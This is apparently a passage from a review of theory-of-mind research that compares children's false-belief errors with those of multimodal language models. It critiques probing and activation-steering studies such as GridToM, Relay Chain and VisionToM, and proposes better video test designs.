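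If the averages refer to the question about the cat, the four-year-olds who failed the opening story must have scored below 0.55 on that question, which neither account explains. Children who go by the real location should have found it easy. Perhaps some of these four-year-olds couldn't follow a story with two animals.

On balance, the experiment makes it hard to argue that children under six never understand belief, although a larger study with a registered prediction would be far more convincing. Rakoczy and Schidelko allow that children may have the concept from about four but sometimes use the simpler rules instead. This compromise matters as much for test design as the original claim, because a child who can reason about beliefs may still have passed a particular test without doing so.

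### Children's errors and models' errors

Nothing interrupts yellow's access in GridToM's true-belief version, so perceptual access reasoning scored 100% in the earlier table of strategies. A model such as Doubao-1.5-Pro, which answered every first-order pair correctly from the text, could have used a rule like this.

Perceptual access reasoning can't explain why models failed GridToM's true-belief version, because a child who used it would have passed. When GPT-4o had the text, it passed the false-belief version and failed the true-belief one, as many five-year-olds do. If its errors have the same cause as children's, that cause must be something other than perceptual access reasoning.

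The word "thinks" pushes both people and models towards the first location, so the pragmatic account seems more promising, but it may not explain the models' answers. In that account, the child is puzzled by an adult's reasons for asking, whereas a model could give the same answer simply through the learned pattern discussed in the last section. Children also seem to react to a false-belief question they have just answered, which a model cannot do if it receives each question in a new session.

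Similar errors in children and models are therefore not evidence of a shared cause, even if the same change to the test reduces them in both. Adding a second protagonist with a false belief raised children's true-belief accuracy. If it also raised a model's, the question might have become less odd, or the contrast might have made the first protagonist's access more prominent in the text. Researchers would have to separate these possibilities in models, as they have had to in children.

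### Three video designs that would expose the rule

Yellow's door should close once and reopen once in both versions of the video. In the true-belief version, white walks from red to purple while the door is open, and yellow then closes the door and opens it again. In the false-belief version, yellow closes the door before white walks and opens it afterwards. The right answers are still purple for the true-belief version and red for the false-belief version. Both videos end with yellow's door open and white out of sight in the purple room. Someone using perceptual access reasoning would treat the reopened door as a new situation, decide that yellow doesn't know where white is, and answer "red" to both.

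A model that always names the first location would get the same scores as one that uses the rule, so researchers need to run GridToM's original pairs as well. A model that uses the rule will pass the original true-belief videos and fail the interrupted ones, while a model that always names the first location will fail both. White must also shut the red door on its way out, or yellow could look out later, see the open door and reasonably conclude that white has gone. Because the answer now depends on the order of events, the model needs numbered frames from before, during and after white's walk.

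**Three locations.** The four-room map that the last section proposed as a test for a first-location habit can also detect perceptual access reasoning. White visits three rooms in turn, and yellow's door closes after the first visit, after the second, or not at all. White's route is the same in all three videos, but the right answers are the first, second and third rooms respectively. A model using perceptual access reasoning would get the last video right. In the other two, it could work out only that yellow is wrong, which leaves two rooms to choose from. It would get both videos right a quarter of the time if it chose at random, and never if it always preferred the same room.

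The children's results show why the test needs both the videos in which yellow's door closes after the first visit and those in which it closes after the second. If a test used only the first kind, anyone who named the place where the object started would get full marks. Extra rooms also give viewers more to keep track of, so each video should include a control question about white's route.

The two-protagonist test adds a second watcher, blue, who waits in a separate room. Both watchers' doors close and reopen, but blue's closes before white walks and yellow's closes afterward. The researchers then ask, in separate sessions, where each watcher thinks white is. Both questions are about the same video, so no stray visual difference between two versions can reveal the answer. The right answers are purple for yellow and red for blue, but the rule would give red for both.

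| | Right answers | Perceptual access reasoning | Always the first location |
|---|---|---|---|
| GridToM's pair | purple, red | purple, red | red, red |
| Interrupted access | purple, red | red, red | red, red |
| Three locations (door closes after first visit, after second, never) | first, second, third | first or second, first or second, third | first, first, first |
| Two protagonists (yellow, blue) | purple, red | red, red | red, red |

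The design with two protagonists has the same flaw as the 2025 experiment. With only two rooms, a model could pass by treating whoever saw the walk as right and whoever missed it as wrong. Adding a third room would fix this. If blue last sees white in the first room, yellow last sees white in the second, and white ends up in the third, both watchers are wrong, but about different rooms. A model then couldn't pass just by sorting them into those who know and those who don't.

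A model could still pass the combined test by naming the last room in which each watcher saw white. This rule is close to the simpler explanation that Onishi and Baillargeon considered for infants. If agents learn only by seeing, it always gives the same answer as tracking their beliefs. A test could separate the two only if a watcher learned where white is in some other way, as Sam does in Kosinski's story when her cousin phones.

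## Do models represent the protagonist's belief internally, and do they use it?

A model may pass a belief test by following a simpler rule, or fail one despite having worked out the right answer internally. Researchers with access to a model's weights can investigate both possibilities by reading and altering its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. In several multimodal language models, they have found information related to what a protagonist saw. It is much less clear whether this information represents the protagonist's belief, or whether the models use it to choose an action.

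### Reading activations and changing them

A model receives text and video as a sequence of tokens, each of which is a piece of a word or a small part of a frame. In every layer, components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head outputs a list of numbers, *x*. Researchers train a linear probe to estimate from this list how likely it is that a given label, such as "this statement is correct", applies:

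*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*θ* · *x* + *b*))).

Training sets the weights *θ* and the constant *b*. The term *θ* · *x* is a weighted sum, so the probe can do very little computation itself. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the information was already in the activations in a simple form, although the model may never use it.

Activation steering tests for use. Researchers treat *θ* as a direction and add a multiple of it to the head's output while the model runs:

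new *x* = *x* + *ασθ*,

where *σ* is how much the activations normally vary along that direction and *α* is the strength of the push. If the answers change, activity along that direction can influence them. A strong push in almost any direction may disturb a model, however, so a random direction makes a useful comparison.

Zhu and colleagues applied both methods to text. They gave Mistral-7B the BigToM story in which a coworker swaps Noor's oat milk for almond milk, followed by a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." If Noor missed the swap, she believes this statement, but the reader knows it is false. Probes on many heads could predict whether a statement was true for the reader. Most did no better than chance at predicting whether it was true for Noor, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were right more than 80% of the time.

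That result requires the model to have already combined the wording of the statement with whether Noor saw the swap. The correct statement for Noor is "almond milk" if she saw the swap and "oat milk" if she didn't, so neither piece of information predicts the label by itself, and no weighted sum of the two does either. The model could, however, have combined them by perceptual access reasoning.

The most effective steering direction was the one for statements that are true for the protagonist but false for the reader. Steering along it raised Mistral's joint accuracy on belief questions from 31% to 58%, while with a random direction it was 32%. On questions about what the protagonist would do, joint accuracy rose only from 26% to 31%. On questions that required inferring a belief from an action, false-belief accuracy rose from 22% to 44% but true-belief accuracy fell from 91% to 61%, so the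 model distinguished the two versions less well.

Later work on text models found these representations fragile. Representations of other people's beliefs shift when researchers make irrelevant changes to the prompt, while those of the omniscient view stay fairly stable, according to the overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) summarises a mechanism proposed by Prakash and colleagues, in which the model looks back at an action and links the character, the object and its state, depending on what the character could see. The same paper adds that one part of the model holds the answer and another selects between belief and reality, but it takes no position on whether any of this counts as believing.

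### How Li and colleagues probed models on GridToM

Li and colleagues adapted this approach to video. They used LLaVA-Next-Video and Qwen2-VL, whose weights are public, and worked as follows.

1. They gave the model a video, its text and a statement such as "The white agent is now in the purple room."
2. They recorded the output of every attention head at the final token, by which point the model has processed the whole input.
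3. They trained a separate probe on each head to tell positive samples from negative ones, using the 148 pairs kept apart from the test set. Three-quarters of these were for training and the rest for validation.
4. They selected the *K* heads whose probes were most accurate on the validation samples.
5. While the model answered the test questions, they added *ασθ* to the outputs of those heads, using each head's own *θ*.

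The accurate heads lay between the middle and final layers. Li and colleagues tried many values of *K* and *α*, and report that steering worked for *α* between about −50 and 50, but that answers deteriorated beyond that range. Steering towards the omniscient perspective helped less than steering towards the protagonist's. They do not report a comparison with a random direction.

How the samples were made affects what the probes can show. In the true-belief version, the positive and negative samples use the same video, but one has a correct statement and the other an incorrect one. In the false-belief version, the positive sample uses yellow's masked view of events, which hides the part beyond the closed door, and the negative sample uses the omniscient view.

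### What steering changed

Steering raised joint accuracy on the first-order questions in every setting.

| | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video with text | 0.8% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2-VL, video with text | 23.6% | 31.2% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video only | 0.4% | 16.4% |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 5.2% | 18.6% |

Higher joint accuracy after steering doesn't necessarily mean better reasoning. Before steering, the models gave the same answer to both versions of at least 90% of the pairs in every setting except Qwen2-VL with video and text. If steering only made their answers more random, joint accuracy would rise towards the 25% expected from independent guessing, and the number of pairs with both answers wrong would rise just as fast. The published scores can be used to check this, in numbers of pairs out of 500.

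| | Before: both right | Before: both wrong | After: both right | After: both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video with text | 4 | 24 | 110 | 33 |
| LLaVA-Next-Video, video only | 2 | 7 | 82 | 54 |
| Qwen2-VL, video only | 26 | 22 | 93 | 63 |

With video and text, the improvement in LLaVA-Next-Video is real. Its answer changed with the door in 143 pairs, 110 of them in the right direction. With video alone, both models changed their answers far more often than before, but only about 60% of the changes were in the right direction. A split at least that good would occur by chance about once in a hundred attempts, which is weaker evidence given that the researchers tried many steering strengths. Most of the video-only gain in joint accuracy could therefore come from less consistent answers.

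The table leaves out Qwen2-VL with video and text because its steered scores contradict each other, as an earlier section showed. The gains printed beside the three scores match them, so a single mistyped digit is unlikely to explain the contradiction. Li and colleagues plot the effect of steering strength separately for the two versions, and may have taken each score from a different setting. If they did this for the other rows, the counts in the table are also unreliable.

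### A belief or a masked video?

Li and colleagues conclude that attention heads can distinguish the perspectives of different agents, and call this evidence of theory of mind. But a probe could separate their false-belief samples just by detecting that part of the picture is missing. A model could represent that difference without representing what the yellow agent believes. The test question is also a different problem, because the model sees only the omniscient video and has to work out what the yellow agent missed.

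The true-belief samples don't require a representation of belief either. The statement gives white's location and doesn't mention yellow, so the probe only has to separate true descriptions of the scene from false ones.

Masking cannot fully explain the effect of steering, though. If the direction represented only that a view is incomplete, steering should push a model towards the first-location answer and lower its true-belief accuracy. With video and text, true-belief accuracy rose instead, from 53.2% to 63.8% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 26.6% to 60.4% in Qwen2-VL. The direction may partly represent whether a statement is true. Li and colleagues based their procedure on a method that Kenneth Li and others published in 2023 for making language models' answers more truthful, and steering of that kind could improve answers to many questions unrelated to belief.

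The second-order probes avoid the masking problem because Li and colleagues trained them only on correct and incorrect belief statements. Steering the models along the probe directions raised second-order joint accuracy with video and text from 0.2% to 10.2% in LLaVA-Next-Video and from 15.4% to 24.2% in Qwen2-VL. However, the true-belief labels for these statements are swapped in the printed examples, so it is uncertain what the probes learned.

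A better first-order probe would copy the design of the Noor experiment. The model would always receive the omniscient video, followed by either "Yellow thinks white is in the purple room" or "Yellow thinks white is in the red room". The correct statement would depend on the door, so neither the video nor the wording alone would determine the label. Researchers could test the trained probe on videos in which yellow's door closes and reopens after white's move. If the probe still identified the correct statement, it would not be detecting the output of perceptual access reasoning, which gives the wrong answer for those videos.

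### Relay Chain

Majumdar and colleagues asked whether a model that represents what an agent has seen also uses that representation to decide what the agent should do. GridToM has no questions about actions, so they built Relay Chain, a task in which two agents hold gates open with levers while a third, the traveller, walks through. A lever-holder should keep holding until she has seen the traveller cross, then let go.

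There are 444 scenarios, each with a true-belief and a false-belief layout. In the false-belief layout, the protagonist's lever is too far from the gate for her to see the event. Moving the lever changes the picture more than GridToM's door does. In 144 of the scenarios the event never happens, for example because the traveller stops short of the gate. The models receive four to eight still frames and answer three yes-or-no questions. For a lever-holder, the right answers are:

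| Did the traveller cross? | Could she see? | Did she see the crossing? | Does she know whether it happened? | Should she let go? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no | no | no |
| no | yes | no | yes | no |
| no | no | no | no | no |

The question "Did she see the crossing?" is about perception, although Majumdar and colleagues call it the belief question. A lever-holder who can't see the gate doesn't know whether the traveller has crossed, and she has no reason to think that the traveller is still waiting. Yellow, by contrast, has an outdated belief that white is in the red room. A model could answer the Relay Chain question perfectly by working out who can see what, without representing any false belief.

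The scenarios without a crossing are useful because a model that always answers "no" to the last question is right in three of the four rows. All four models did this for both lever-holders and never advised letting go, even when the lever-holder had just watched the traveller cross.

On the belief question, the models' activations seemed to contain more than their answers revealed.

| | Probe accuracy | TB accuracy | FB accuracy |
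|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 81.5% | 100% | 20.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 94.5% | 79.3% | 30.7% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 78.1% | 80.0% | 20.0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 93.3% | 89.3% | 2.0% |

When the crossing had happened, LLaVA-Next-Video answered that the protagonist had seen it in 80% of cases, both when she could see it and when she could not. InternVL2.5 gave that answer more often when she could not see it. Majumdar and colleagues write that the models use their belief representation on this question but not on the question about action. These scores suggest that the models barely use that representation on either question.

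### What the Relay Chain probes detect

Majumdar and colleagues checked for the masking problem. Their original samples also mixed the protagonist's restricted view with the omniscient one. When they retrained the probes on omniscient views alone, the best accuracy changed by at most two percentage points, so masking doesn't explain these results.

In another control, they shuffled the labels at random and retrained the probes, whose accuracy fell to about 50%. This shows that the probes cannot simply memorise arbitrary labels and then do well on new examples. They also take it to show that the original probes did not rely on superficial cues, but shuffling breaks the link between the labels and every cue, superficial or not, so accuracy would have fallen to chance either way.

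The baseline may also be higher than 50%. In 588 of the 888 cases (444 scenarios, each in two layouts), the correct statement is that the protagonist did *not* see the event. A probe that detected only the word "not" would be right about 66% of the time, which makes LLaVA-Next-Video's 78.1% look modest.

When clips were cut off a quarter of the way through the story, the best probe on Qwen2-VL was already 100% accurate. Majumdar and colleagues infer that the model forms the representation early, but the traveller has probably not reached the gate by then, so nothing in the frames could show whether the lever-holder saw a crossing. The perfect score therefore suggests that the probe was picking up something else, perhaps in the accompanying text.

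### Steering one answer and asking for another

Earlier steering experiments mostly pushed a model along one direction and measured its answers to the matching question. With their Cross-Axis Routing Diagnostic (CARD), Majumdar and colleagues pushed along the belief direction and measured the answers to a different question. They steered the 56 heads with the most accurate probes, at strengths of −10 and +10. The table shows the share of 144 scenarios in which the answer differed between the two strengths. All the scenarios have the same lever-holder as protagonist. The last column shows how steering along the direction for "Should she let go?" affected the answers to that question.

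| | Did she see? | Does she know? | Should she let go? | Should she let go? (own direction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 15.3% | 29.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-4 | 33.3% | 29.9% | 4.9% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 41.0% | 40.3% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL2.5 | 31.9% | 29.9% | 5.6% | 0% |

Steering along the belief direction changed many answers about seeing and knowing but hardly any about acting. Majumdar and colleagues call this a routing failure, meaning that the models represent the relevant information but don't use it to choose an action. They found the same pattern when they removed the belief direction from the activations instead of adding it.

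The last column weakens that conclusion. If the information about belief were failing to reach the action answer, steering along the action direction should still change that answer, but it changed nothing in any of the four models. The models may be so strongly biased toward answering "no" that steering of this strength can't shift them, whatever the direction represents. In that case the experiment can't show whether the belief information reaches the action answer.

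Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model four times larger, had a true-belief accuracy of 30.6% on the action question at every steering strength, and a false-belief accuracy of 100%. Always answering "no" would produce exactly these scores, because the traveller fails to cross in 44 of that lever-holder's 144 scenarios (30.6%).

The changed answers about seeing also don't show that the model has a usable representation of what the protagonist saw. In Gemma-4, moving from −10 to +10 shifted the difference between true-belief and false-belief accuracy by 67 points but left their average unchanged. A push towards "yes" regardless of what she could see would have the same effect, because it would correct answers in one layout and spoil them in the other.

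Majumdar and colleagues also tested their steering on CLEVR, a set of pictures of simple coloured objects, to confirm that it could change answers at all. It could, but steering Gemma-4 along its direction for *shape* raised its accuracy at *counting* by 60 points, compared with 26 points for the counting direction. So a direction's effect on a question is poor evidence that the direction represents what the question is about. Steering along a random direction would have shown how much of the effect any direction would produce.

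The evidence from prompting is easier to interpret. Majumdar and colleagues tried twelve versions of the action question. One stated the rule that a lever-holder should let go only if she can see that the traveller has crossed, and another gave two worked examples. Accuracy exceeded 50% in both layouts for only five of 192 combinations of prompt, model and role. Majumdar and colleagues discount four of the five because accuracy was higher in the false-belief layout. This criterion is puzzling, since a perfect model would be equally accurate in both layouts.

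One of their results looks like a partial success. When the prompt gave numerical penalties for letting go too early and holding on too long, Gemma-4 scored 70% on the true-belief layout and 86% on the false-belief one for the second lever-holder. It could not have reached both scores by always holding, by always letting go after a crossing, or by mixing the two. Apparently, at least one small model can make some use of what the protagonist saw if the prompt states the penalties.

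### Steering models that have only the video

Liu and colleagues developed a steering method, VisionToM, for questions about video without accompanying text. It adds two corrections to a model's attention heads. For the visual correction, they altered the frames with faint noise designed to make the model answer wrongly, then averaged the difference between its activations on clean and altered frames. For the reasoning correction, they trained small networks to turn the activations produced by a wrong answer into those produced by the right one. They trained on 30% of the EgoToM questions and tested on the rest.

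| Accuracy on EgoToM belief questions | Unsteered | Random direction | VisionToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next-Video | 38.9% | 39.2% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 35.6% | 36.0% | 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 43.6% | 43.6% | 59.8% |

The random direction had almost no effect, so VisionToM's corrections contain something relevant to the task. In LLaVA-Next-Video, the whole gain on belief questions came from the reasoning correction. That correction learns from the labelled answers, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote with knowledge of what the camera wearer did next. It may have captured how those answers differ from the wrong options rather than anything about the wearer's beliefs.

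Liu and colleagues also applied the correction learned on EgoToM to MMToM-QA, without retraining. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on belief questions rose from 47.0% to 64.3% with video alone. Training on MMToM-QA itself raised it to 70.7%. They take this as a sign that the correction captures reasoning that transfers between datasets. However, a model that always answered "thinks it is inside" would score about 67% on these questions, because that answer is right for two of the three equally common types. Separate scores for the three types would show whether the correction had only made the model choose this answer more often.

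### Acting on a belief that the prompt supplies

Yan and colleagues tested how models act but did not examine their internal representations. In their game, an agent called Marie knows which of two boxes holds a treasure, and her partner doesn't. Marie should help or mislead him, depending on the condition. The same model controls both agents. Over ten rounds, they move, turn, show facial expressions and occasionally talk, and then the box nearest the partner opens.

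None of the eleven multimodal language models reliably produced the expected outcome more than half the time in any of the four conditions. PCM-LLM, a system with a purpose-built theory of mind module, produced it in 70% to 92% of trials. For nearly all the multimodal models, the box the partner ended up beside had no reliable relation to where the treasure was.

These failures are weak evidence about whether the models represent beliefs. The prompt lists each agent's preferences and position as text, so Marie's model doesn't have to infer from the video what her partner knows. Three models also failed at a much more basic level, leaving the partner beside neither box in most trials. In one game played by Qwen3-VL-8B, Marie told her partner which box was right and he acknowledged it, but his recorded preferences never changed and he moved towards the other box.

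Yan and colleagues tested no human players and no model above 15 billion parameters, so their results may not apply to larger models. In the Director Task experiments of October 2026, several much stronger models usually chose the block the director could see and was referring to, at least when the researchers did not first ask what the director could see.
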